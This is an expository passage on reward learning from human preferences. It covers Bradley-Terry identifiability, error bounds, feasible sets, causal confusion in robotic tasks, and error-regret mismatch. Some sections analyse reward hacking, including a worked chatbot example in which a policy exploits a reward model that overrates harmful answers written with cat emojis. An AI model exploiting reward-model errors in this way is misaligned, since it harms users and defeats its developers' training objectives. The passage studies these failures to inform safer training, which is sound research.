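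Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, worked out what happens when Ford's condition fails. Suppose that segments A and B have each beaten the other once, and that B and D have each beaten C in their only comparison with it. Chains of wins lead in both directions between A and B, so the fitted probability that A beats B lies strictly between 0 and 1, and here it is 0.5. Chains lead from A, B and D to C but none lead back, so each of the three beats C with a fitted probability of 1, even though nobody compared A with C. No chain connects A and D in either direction, so Butler and Whelan call the probability that A beats D arbitrary, meaning that every value from 0 to 1 occurs in some maximum likelihood solution.

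This case differs from the one with action 5, though, because A and D are in the same connected graph. Under the Bradley-Terry model even a poor segment wins sometimes, so with enough repeated labels C will beat both B and D at least once, the missing routes will appear, and the estimate will become finite. The number of labels this takes depends on the gaps in return. The chance that 100 labels all favour the better of two segments is under 1% if their returns differ by 3, and above 99% if they differ by 10.

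Bong and Rinaldo found a condition, applicable to any pattern of comparisons, under which Ford's condition very probably holds. Their condition uses the Fisher information matrix, which combines how often people compare each pair with the factor p(1 − p) for that pair. The second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix, λ₂, measures how much information an average label gives about the least well-measured contrast between items. It is zero if the graph is disconnected. If λ₂ is at least 2 ln(d)/n, for d items and n labels, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√d. This bound is 2% for 10,000 items but useless for a handful. Earlier results either assumed that no contest is too one-sided or applied only to particular patterns of comparison.

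The theory of logistic regression, which Butler and Whelan build on, gives a similar condition for rewards that are linear in features. The fit has no finite solution if some set of weights scores the preferred trajectory at least as high as the other in every comparison, and strictly higher in at least one. Such weights usually exist when the model has more adjustable weights than there are comparisons. A finite answer then requires some restraint on the size of the reward, and different restraints can produce different answers.

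### An error bound that covers only the compared directions

Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a fitted linear reward that makes the distinction between sampling error and missing directions precise. Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the maximum likelihood estimate, and x₁ to xₙ the feature differences of the n compared pairs. The data covariance is

Σ_D = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and for any vector v they define ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀ Σ_D v). Their Lemma 1.1 states that, under certain regularity conditions and with probability at least 1 − δ,

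‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where d is the number of features and C does not depend on n. With a hundred times as many labels, the bound is about ten times smaller.

The quantity on the left is easier to interpret than it looks. Multiplying it out gives

‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ = (1/n) Σ [(θ̂ − θ*) · xᵢ]².

Each term in the sum is the squared error in the predicted difference in return for one compared pair. The left-hand side of the lemma is therefore the root-mean-square error over only the pairs that people judged. For comparisons of whole trajectories, xᵢ becomes the difference between the two trajectories' total features, and the interpretation is the same.

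An ordinary norm is zero only for the zero vector. This one is a semi-norm, which means that it can be zero for other vectors too, namely those orthogonal to every xᵢ. In the five-action example, with half the labels on each query, an error of e₁ to e₅ in the five rewards has a squared semi-norm of

½(e₂ − e₃)² + ½(e₁ − e₄)².

A fitted reward that overrates actions 1 and 4 by 1,000 each and gets the rest right has zero error on this measure. The lemma holds for that reward with any number of labels, but it contains no information about the direction in which the reward is wrong.

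Zhu and colleagues also give a version with a true norm, which they get by adding a small positive number λ to every diagonal entry of Σ_D. This measures errors in all directions, but the bound gains a term:

C √[(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²].

B is the assumed limit on the length of the weight vector. In a direction that no comparison covers, the new norm multiplies an error by √λ. Dividing by √λ to recover the size of the error gives a bound that never falls below C × B, however large n becomes. For these directions, the lemma adds nothing to the assumption that the weight vector is no longer than B.

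The constant γ in this version equals p(1 − p) at a return difference of LB, where L is the maximum length of a feature vector. If the allowed rewards include very large return differences, γ is tiny and the bound is loose even in the directions the data cover.

In some cases the semi-norm is enough. Zhu and colleagues point out that λ can be zero if every weight vector under consideration is orthogonal to the uncovered directions. When each item has its own unknown reward, Σ_D is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph. If the graph is connected, the only uncovered direction is the one that raises all rewards equally. Requiring the rewards to sum to zero removes that direction, and the bound then covers all the remaining ones.

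### Feasible sets and the worst case

The feasible set contains all the reward functions that fit the available comparisons equally well. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) build a general method around this set, finding the rewards consistent with each piece of feedback and intersecting the results. An exactly known preference probability restricts the reward to a plane. A "hard preference", meaning only that one trajectory's return is at least as high as another's, restricts it to one side of a plane. With finite data, a probability is known only approximately, so the plane becomes a slab. More labels for the same comparison make the slab thinner but do not restrict the reward in directions parallel to the plane.

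In the five-action example, the two probabilities leave three of the five dimensions free. If people had given only hard preferences, we could conclude that R2 ≥ R3 and R1 ≥ R4. This would still imply that (1,2) is at least as good as (3,4), but the difference could be zero or any positive number.

Knowing the minimum margin of each comparison tells us more than knowing only the order, because the margins add up along a chain. If A beats B by at least 1 and B beats C by at least 2, then A beats C by at least 3. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies this to demonstrators of unequal skill. The chain with the largest total gives a lower bound on the gap between the best and worst policies, and this bound rules out degenerate rewards that treat all policies alike.

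If the rewards are bounded, so are the differences that the comparisons don't determine. Suppose we know that every reward in the example lies between 0 and 3. The difference between (1,4) and (2,3) can then be as high as 3, with rewards of 3, 1, 0 and 1 for actions 1 to 4, or as low as −3, with rewards of 2, 3, 2 and 0. Estimating the difference as 0 guarantees an error of at most 3. Calculating it from an arbitrary reward function in the feasible set could give an error as large as 6.

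For any task that uses the reward, Lazzati and Metelli recommend choosing the output whose loss is smallest under the worst reward in the feasible set. They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the feedback for that task. Skalse and colleagues had asked only whether all the rewards that fit the data are equivalent for a given purpose. Uninformativeness measures how large the loss can be when they are not. Even a very large feasible set can be harmless if the task depends only on differences that the data fix.

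Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one such task, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It searches the feasible set for the rewards that make the difference in expected return largest and smallest. If those differences are M and m, it outputs (M + m)/2, with a worst-case error of (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex optimisation problems, so any local optimum is also a global one. The algorithm accepts hard preferences between trajectories or between policies, as well as demonstrations known to be close to optimal. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

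One example uses a simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object. Alice values reaching a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2. The algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The algorithm receives six pieces of feedback: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories. The rewards that fit all six give differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm outputs the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. This estimate is only 0.19 from the true difference, but the range includes zero, so six pieces of feedback about a reward with three unknowns do not establish which of the two policies Alice prefers.

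The experiment is a small proof of concept, and it used the exact policies and transition probabilities instead of estimates. The method also assumes that all feedback is correct. One mistaken response can exclude the true reward from the feasible set, and the worst-case guarantee then no longer applies.

Most methods for learning from preferences never calculate this range. According to Lazzati and Metelli, these methods take an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. On the simulated road, doing so could have doubled the worst-case error to 1.64.

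## How a reward model assigns values to trajectories nobody compared

A method that outputs a single reward function has to pick one from the feasible set, and the comparisons can't guide this choice. The choice depends on the method's inductive bias, which is everything apart from the data that makes it favour one function over another. Some biases are explicit assumptions, such as a list of the features that people care about. Others are side effects of how engineers build and train a neural network.

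### From no extrapolation to exact values

Suppose the reward for a second of driving depends only on speed. People prefer 60 km/h to 50 km/h 73% of the time, so the reward at 60 is higher by 1. Only differences matter, so we can set the reward at 50 to 0. The rewards we infer for other speeds depend entirely on what we assume.

The weakest assumption is that each speed has its own independent reward, stored as one entry in a table. The comparison gives no information about 55 or 100 km/h, but a program still has to store a number for each. If the program fits the table by small adjustments that raise the likelihood, an entry that affects no comparison keeps its starting value. In the five-action example, a table that starts at 0 ends with rewards of 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 for actions 1 to 4. Action 5 stays at 0 and ranks third, although no comparison supports that ranking.

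A stronger assumption limits how fast the reward can change. If it changes by at most L per km/h, and the data fix the reward at speed x, then the reward at any other speed y satisfies

r(x) − L|y − x| ≤ r(y) ≤ r(x) + L|y − x|.

With L = 0.2, the reward at 70 km/h must be within 2 of the reward at 60, so it lies between −1 and 3. The strongest assumption here is that the reward is linear in speed, which turns these intervals into exact values:

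| Assumption about the reward | 55 km/h | 70 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate value for each speed | anything | anything | anything |
| Changes by at most 0.2 per km/h | 0 to 1 | −1 to 3 | −7 to 9 |
| Linear in speed | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

Above 60 km/h, the interval in the second row widens by 0.4 for every extra km/h. People might prefer 70 km/h to 60 km/h between 12% and 88% of the time. For 100 km/h against 60 km/h, the range is 0.03% to 99.97%, so the assumption barely constrains the preference.

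The data can rule out values of L that are too small, but can't confirm that any value is large enough. Here, the comparison rules out any L below 0.1, but the reward could still change slowly between 50 and 60 and then drop sharply at 80, where the tyres start to lose their grip. The bound also requires a sensible measure of distance, because a car one centimetre from a wall and a car touching it are close in position but have very different rewards.

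When the reward is linear in known features and the span condition holds, the model gives exact values at any distance from the data. In this example, one comparison sets the weight at 0.1 per km/h, so the reward at 300 km/h is exactly 25. That value follows from the linear model, but few passengers would agree with it.

### How a neural network fills in the rest

A neural network gives a number for every input without an explicit assumption of this kind. Many networks, including those in the two robotics studies below, compute functions made of straight pieces joined at kinks. Training adjusts the slopes and moves the kinks until the function fits the comparisons. Beyond the last kink in any direction, the function continues in a straight line.

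For example, a network could fit the speed comparison with a slope of 0.1 everywhere, which gives 100 km/h a reward of 5. Another could fit it equally well with the same slope up to 65 km/h and a slope of −0.1 above that, but it would give 100 km/h a reward of −2.

Several design choices affect which function training finds. The architecture determines which functions are easy to represent and which inputs the network treats as similar. The random starting weights matter most where the data have little influence. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Pretraining on other data gives the network features it can reuse when it learns the reward.

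### Features that vary together

In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level. Agents can confuse running right with getting the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses this example to illustrate goal misgeneralisation, and calls similar mistakes in reward learning "reward confusion".

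Suppose people compare segments in which the agent gets the coin and reaches the end with segments in which it does neither, and prefer the former 88% of the time. If w_coin and w_end are the rewards for the two events, the comparisons determine only that

w_coin + w_end = 2.

Rewards of 2 and 0 fit the comparisons perfectly, and so do 0 and 2, or 5 and −3, because each pair sums to 2. More comparisons of the same kind can't show how to divide that sum.

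How the reward is divided between the coin and the right-hand end matters once a policy can reach one without the other. On a new level with the coin on the left and time to reach only one side, an agent maximizing the first reward function goes to the coin, while an agent maximizing the second goes to the empty right-hand end.

Training still divides the reward between the coin and the end, but the division depends on the units used to record them. If both weights start at 0, they receive identical updates and both finish at 1, so the coin and the empty end have the same value. If a programmer changes the units and records reaching the end as 10 instead of 1, the same training procedure attributes 1.98 of the reward to the end and only 0.02 to the coin.

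Real features are often strongly correlated, though rarely perfectly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that correlations among drivers' values made those values harder to learn in their Shanghai route-choice task. If faster routes also tend to use less fuel, few choices will show whether a driver cares about speed or fuel.

### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robotics tasks with known true rewards. In Reacher, an arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a patient's arm.

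They trained an expert policy on the true reward for each task, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones to produce 324 trajectories of varying quality. The true reward supplied error-free labels for all 52,326 pairs. After fitting a reward model, they tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 new trajectories of the same kind, and trained a policy on it for a million steps. The results are averages over three runs:

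| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

Poor reinforcement learning can't explain the low success rates, because the learned reward scored the bad policies higher than the good ones. In Feeding, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 124. Under the true reward, they scored −27 and 129 respectively.

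In nearly all the Feeding training data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the distance to the mouth and the signed difference in position changed together. The reward model relied on the signed difference and failed when the spoon passed the mouth, because the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the patient's head.

In Reacher, the arm's rotation speed was slightly correlated with the true reward in the training data, and the reward model assigned slightly more reward to faster rotation. This hardly mattered at the speeds in the data. But the trained policy folded the arm and spun it much faster than in the training trajectories, so the small effect of speed added up to a large predicted reward.

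Removing inputs that don't affect the true reward greatly improved performance in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the true reward depends on the misleading input, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. In a separate Feeding experiment, hiding the information about the food reduced the success rate from 97% to 4%. The policy trained on the learned reward brought the spoon to the mouth but let the food fall off. A policy trained on the true reward without that information still succeeded 99% of the time, so the reward model needed it even though the policy did not.

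More comparisons helped in some tasks. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. A larger reward network didn't reliably help. In one test, the larger network matched the true reward better than the smaller one on the states in the comparison data, but worse on the states that policies reached during training.

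HalfCheetah, a running task, was a partial exception. With the two larger datasets, the good policy scored about as high under the learned reward as the policy trained on that reward, or higher. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

In these experiments the comparisons came from a fixed dataset. When people instead compare segments from an agent that is still learning, the reward model and the agent are trained together, and the agent can do well even if the reward is badly wrong outside the compared segments. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing learned rewards and using them to train new agents from scratch.

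In HalfCheetah, they fitted each reward to 2,000 simulated comparisons of 50-step segments. They varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each reward.

The original agents performed better with more training, but the new agents performed worse. A likely reason is that the agents trained for 8 million steps spent most of their time running well, so nearly all the compared segments had high true rewards. The agents trained for 1 million steps produced a wider mix. A new agent starts by moving at random, and the 8-million-step dataset contains few comparisons that show how to get from random movement to good running. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they did not see the same effect in a small grid world.

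A second grid world shows the mechanism more clearly. It has an inside and an outside, connected by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outside. The reward network takes each cell as a separate input. If a cell never appears in a comparison and training doesn't penalize large weights, the cell's weights keep their random starting values. Training still changes the later layers that those weights feed into, so the cell's reward is largely accidental.

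Some of these accidental rewards were higher than any reward inside the compared trajectories. When the team used a single reward network, some new agents did better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to zero. Averaging five networks eliminated these failures without changing the original agents' performance much.

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose reward can't train a new agent has learned a policy rather than a reward function. This matters if someone wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm, but it may not if they only need the original agent in its original environment. The evidence comes from simple tasks, and the researchers caution that remedies that work on these tasks may not work at larger scale.

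Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct an existing reward function. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in the glucose task, performance fell when the new policy trained for many more steps than the policies used during the repair.

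### When the environment changes

A new environment can make the problem worse by allowing events that were impossible in training. Suppose a household robot trains in a simulation where one door is always locked. No segment shows the robot going through the door, so even unlimited comparisons of all possible segments leave the reward for going through it undetermined. If the door is open in a real home, the robot's behaviour there depends on whatever value the reward model happened to assign. Skalse and colleagues note that when two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward depends mostly on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm.

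Their Theorem 4.2 shows that data that can be calculated from a Q-function, such as expert demonstrations, are vulnerable to much smaller changes. A Q-function gives the expected return after taking a particular action in a particular state.

Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability, and the true reward is 1 in both cases. The Q-function depends only on the average reward, so it would be the same if A had a reward of −54 and B had a reward of 56. Now suppose that in the new environment A happens 60% of the time. The average is still 1 under the true reward, but under the alternative it is

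0.6 × (−54) + 0.4 × 56 = −10.

Other pairs of numbers with the same original average could produce any result. By the theorem, this is possible simultaneously for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, however slightly. The reward must depend on the next state, because a reward that depended only on the current state and action would be a single number, fixed by the original average.

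The theorem doesn't directly apply to comparisons of return, because a segment shows which outcome occurred. Given two segments that differ only in whether they lead to A or B, people would be indifferent under the true reward but would choose B almost every time under the alternative.

Even unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories leave potential shaping undetermined, but shaping never changes the optimal policies in any environment with the same discount factor. These comparisons therefore still identify the best policy if the new environment only changes the probabilities of transitions the agent could already reach. This is no longer guaranteed when new transitions become possible, as with the unlocked door.

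If people judge segments by regret instead of return, Theorem 4.2 does apply, because regret is calculated from the optimal Q-function. Their answers would then identify the best policy in the training environment, but might not in another.

### What generalisation to new text requires

Almost none of the prompts and responses that a language model's reward model scores appear in its training data. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use ideas from causal inference to set out conditions under which a reward model can predict preferences between new responses. They treat the texts a person sees like treatments in a medical trial, and ask what the person would have preferred if they had seen different texts.

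The simplest version has three conditions. First, the recorded answer must be the person's actual preference for the pair they saw. Second, there must be no hidden factor that influences both which texts people see and how they judge them. For example, medical experts may ask more technical questions and also prefer more technical answers, so their choices may not predict what other users want. Third, every combination of a prompt and two responses must have some chance of appearing in the data, though a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them.

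Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace the last condition with two weaker ones. The reward must depend on the text only through a set of underlying features, such as truthfulness and length, and every combination of those features must have some chance of appearing. The expected answer for a new pair is then the average answer for observed pairs with the same features.

Meeting one of these two conditions makes the other harder to meet. A longer list of features is more likely to include everything that matters, but it also creates more combinations. Twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million combinations for a single response. Assuming a linear reward avoids this growth, but it is a much stronger assumption. In practice, the learner also has to discover the features for itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a reward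 model may generalise even when some of them fail.

They tested the effect of correlated features on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses with scores for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction-following a weight of ¾, and used it to label the comparisons. Each reward model learned from 15,000 pairs without seeing the scores. The training sets differed in how strongly the two features were correlated. One test used new pairs with the same correlation, and the other used only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better:

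| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, features opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The problem that appears in the second test is almost invisible in the first. Correlation explains only part of the gap. Opposed features partly cancel, so these pairs tend to have smaller differences in reward, and accuracy was 4.8 points lower even with uncorrelated training data. At a correlation of 0.9, the gap was 9.8 points. The original dataset has a correlation of 0.63, so the third row is close to normal conditions.

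High correlation leaves few informative pairs. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the proportion of pairs in which the features conflict is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

This is 50% for uncorrelated features and 14% at a correlation of 0.9. It reaches zero only at a correlation of exactly 1, as in the coin example. At lower correlations, more data can in principle separate the features.

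A second experiment varied how strongly people's goals correlated with their prompts. Some people judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, and the reward model received the goal as an input. When each goal appeared only with its own type of prompt, a standard reward model was 64% accurate on the usual combinations and 55% accurate when the researchers swapped them. When goals were assigned independently of prompts, it was 61% and 60% accurate. A model designed to ignore the link between goals and prompts did better on swapped combinations only when the training data included some of them.

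### Evidence for optimism

Some extrapolation works. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which can have covered only a tiny fraction of its possible movements. The UltraFeedback results also show generalisation, because all the test pairs were new. The reward models scored 68% to 69% on pairs with the same correlation as their training data, while a table with a separate reward for each response would have scored 50%.

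These models relied heavily on pretraining. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, to convert each prompt and response into a list of numbers. They trained only a small network on top and left the language model unchanged. Its existing representation of text therefore contained enough information about truthfulness and instruction-following for 15,000 comparisons to be useful on new responses. The experiment didn't include an equivalent model without pretraining, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from this representation.

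The Itch Scratching task gives another reason to expect good representations to help. Larger datasets and networks did not produce a successful policy, even though the inputs contained all the necessary information. Performance improved much more when Tien and colleagues added one input indicating whether the robot had scratched the itch. Their reward networks had to learn every such concept from the comparisons, whereas a pretrained network may already represent many of the concepts people use to judge behaviour.

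But a reward model can't learn from pretraining which of two correlated concepts people care about. The reward models that scored 67.6% on familiar combinations and 57.8% on opposed ones used the same pretrained representation in both cases.

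## Why a reward model with low error can still produce a bad policy

A reward model can rank nearly all new pairs correctly and still train bad policies, as in the robot-feeding task. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term error-regret mismatch for such cases, in which the reward model has low error on its training distribution but its optimal policy does badly under the true reward. The paper examines which data distributions prevent this mismatch, regardless of which reward model training produces.

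### Safe and unsafe data distributions

Let D be the distribution of state-action pairs on which the reward model trains, R the true reward and R̂ the reward model. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward. The normalised regret of π is

Reg(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J),

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies. The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst has a regret of 1. A regret of 0.1 means that the policy gives up a tenth of the gap between them. (The regret of a segment, which Knox and colleagues use to model human judgments, is a different quantity.)

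The error of the reward model is the average of

|R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / (max R − min R)

over pairs drawn from D. For a chosen error level ε and regret level L, the distribution D is safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε has only optimal policies with regret below L. A single reward model that breaks this rule makes D unsafe. The definition uses the exact average under D, so a larger sample from the same distribution can't make an unsafe distribution safe.

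This error concerns the rewards, whereas a reward model learned from preferences is fitted to comparisons. A model with accurate rewards also predicts comparisons accurately. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an error of δ in a difference in return changes the preference probability by at most δ/4. Fluri and colleagues prove similar relations for several common training objectives, so their examples of unsafe distributions apply to comparisons too. Their positive results don't extend to comparisons as easily, because adding a large constant to every reward creates a large error but doesn't affect comparisons between trajectories of equal length.

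One of their examples is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. People can write a harmful answer in many styles, and some of these are very rare in the data, such as an answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. Here is a version with made-up numbers and only three possible responses:

| Response | True reward | Share of data | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 60% | 1 |
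| Harmful answer, plain text | 0 | 39.9% | 0 |
| Harmful answer, cat emojis | 0 | 0.1% | 1.1 |

The reward model is wrong only about the emoji answer, so its average error is 0.001 × 1.1, or about 0.1%. The optimal policy for this model gives the emoji answer every time and has a regret of 1. The distribution is therefore unsafe for an error level of 1%.

### Small enough errors are harmless

Theorem 3.1 shows that if D gives every state-action pair a positive probability, then for any regret level L above 0 there is an error level ε at which D is safe. If the average error is ε, the error at any one pair (s, a) is at most ε/D(s, a), with both errors measured as fractions of the reward range. As ε shrinks, every learned reward therefore approaches the true one, and once ε is small enough, every policy that is optimal for the learned reward has regret below L under the true reward.

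In the chatbot example, the emoji answer becomes optimal only if its learned reward is at least as high as that of a refusal. This can happen if the reward model overrates the emoji answer by 1, which adds 0.001 to the average error, or underrates refusals by 1, which adds 0.6. Any mixture of the two adds an amount in between. This distribution is therefore safe for every ε below 0.001.

Proposition 3.2 gives a sufficient level for the general case. D is safe if

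ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × D_min × L,

where D_min is the probability of the least likely state-action pair. Apart from the factor √2, the bound follows in three steps:

1. Every pair has a probability of at least D_min, so the errors at all pairs add up to at most ε × (range of R)/D_min.
2. The discounted number of visits to a pair lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Replacing R with R̂ therefore changes the difference in return between two policies by at most the total error divided by 1 − γ.
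3. The policy that is optimal for R̂ does at least as well under R̂ as the truly best policy does. Under R, it can fall short by no more than the amount in step 2. Dividing by the range of J gives the regret, which must be below L.

Take a discount factor of 0.9, a smallest probability of one in a million, a regret level of 0.1, and returns whose range is ten times that of the rewards. The bound is then

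(0.1/1.414) × 10 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸.

If the reward model is wrong by the full reward range at a single pair that has a probability of one in a million, its average error is already 14 times this limit. Fluri and colleagues show that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof couldn't relax it much.

If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, as in Zhu and colleagues' bound, reducing it from 1% to 7 × 10⁻⁸ takes about 20 billion times as many labels. The assumptions behind these numbers are also favorable. With a discount factor of 0.9, the range of returns can't exceed ten times the range of rewards, and the smallest probability can be one in a million only if there are at most a million pairs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token responses, so the least likely one has a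 probability of at most about 10⁻⁴⁷.

### How to build a bad reward model with low error

In practice, developers stop training at some achievable error level. By Proposition 3.3, D is unsafe at a fixed error level ε if some policy has regret of at least L and the state-action pairs it visits have a total probability below ε under D.

The proof needs only one reward model:

R̂(s, a) = max R if the bad policy ever visits (s, a), and R(s, a) otherwise.

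This model is wrong only on the bad policy's pairs, and by no more than the range of R, so its average error is below ε. Under R̂, the bad policy collects max R at every step. R̂ never exceeds max R, so the bad policy is optimal for R̂. If other policies tie with it, we can raise the rewards on its pairs slightly and still keep the average error below ε.

If the data come from a driver who keeps to the right-hand lane, a reward model can give the left-hand lane any value with little effect on its average error.

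The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A car that drives normally for an hour and then crashes shares nearly all its state-action pairs with good driving, so the proposition doesn't apply to it. But a reward model could overrate only the crash. If crashes are rare enough in the data, this can make crashing optimal under the reward model with only a small average error.

### Tasks with no safe distribution

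More varied data would help with any particular bad policy, but a task may have too many bad policies for the data to cover. Suppose a task has at least 1/ε policies (100 for an error level of 1%) that each have a regret of L or more, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state. The data distribution's probabilities for all the state-action pairs they visit add up to at most 1, so for at least one of these policies, the pairs it visits have a total probability of ε or less. The construction above works for that policy, so every data distribution for such a task is unsafe (Corollary 3.4).

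Fluri and colleagues argue that these conditions are not that uncommon, since a chatbot can give harmful answers in many different styles, with one policy for each style. The example meets the conditions most clearly if every prompt is dangerous. If two policies use different styles for harmful answers but give the same answers about the weather, they overlap and don't meet the condition. The harmful answers must also lower the average reward enough to produce a regret of L. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and a harmful answer loses no more reward than a dull answer to an ordinary question, a policy can give a harmful answer to every dangerous prompt and still have low regret.

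Theorem 3.5 gives an exact test of whether a data distribution D is safe for training without a penalty. For each task and regret level, there is a matrix M such that D is safe exactly when every entry of M·D exceeds ε times the range of R. In the three-response chatbot, D is safe exactly when each response has a probability above ε. The safe distributions form a triangle inside the triangle of all distributions, and the inner triangle disappears when ε reaches one third. Calculating M requires the true reward and the transition probabilities, so the test is useful for theory and toy problems but can't be used to show that a real dataset is safe.

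### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

None of these results limit how far the policy can move from the data. A penalty for moving away from a reference policy should make the reward model's rare mistakes harder to exploit, and Theorem 4.1 gives conditions under which the trained policy improves on the reference. Suppose D has full support, the penalty is smallest at the reference policy, and training on the true reward with the penalty would move the policy away from the reference. Then, if the reward model's error is small enough, the trained policy has lower regret than the reference. This is because the policy that maximises true return minus the penalty scores higher on that objective than the reference does. Its penalty can't be smaller than the reference's, so its true return must be higher. A sufficiently accurate reward model preserves this improvement.

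As before, the required error can be impractically small. In Theorem 4.2, Fluri and colleagues show that D is unsafe if the pairs visited by some deterministic policy with a regret of 1 have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C) under D. The finite constant C depends on the task, the penalty, its weight and the regret level. The construction is similar, but the learned reward on those pairs must also be high enough to outweigh the penalty. This increases the error on the pairs, so they must be rarer to keep the average error below ε.

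With a KL penalty, the calculation is simple. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a study of image generators, writes the consequence as a ratio:

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp[(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))/β].

Suppose the chatbot's reference policy matches the response probabilities in the data, and β = 0.1. With a learned reward of 1.1 for the emoji answer, the trained policy gives that answer 0.45% of the time, so the penalty prevents the failure. With a learned reward of 2, it gives the emoji answer 97% of the time, although the average error is still only 0.2%.

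Making the emoji answer rarer doesn't help. This table shows the learned reward at which the trained policy gives the emoji answer 90% of the time:

| Emoji answers in the data | Learned reward needed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 | 1.9 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 in a million | 2.6 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in a billion | 3.2 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The reward needed grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, while the mistake's effect on the average error shrinks in proportion to the rarity. Strengthening the penalty to β = 1 raises the reward needed in the second row to about 17, but even a perfect reward model would then leave harmful answers at 20%.

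*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a small prediction error under the reference policy does not guarantee that the trained policy has high value, because the optimal policy depends exponentially on the reward.

Theorem 6.1 applies this to the usual language-model setting, with pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy, Bradley-Terry preferences and a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and each prompt has at least one response that is both bad enough and unlikely enough, the data are unsafe for any distribution of prompts. Error here means error in the predicted preference probabilities, so the result doesn't depend on the gap between reward error and comparison error. In the second row of the table, the faulty reward raises the average loss on comparisons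 by only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet the conditions because these models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of all possible responses.

### Limits on the size of the mistake

These constructions need a bad response whose learned reward is well above that of any good response. If the reward model can only output numbers between 0 and 1, a KL penalty with weight β keeps the probability of every response below exp(1/β) times its reference probability. With β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the compared responses came from the reference policy, an average error of 10⁻⁶ under the data can grow to at most 0.022 under the trained policy, however rare the worst response is. Halving β raises the factor to 485 million and the bound to 485, which is too large to be useful.

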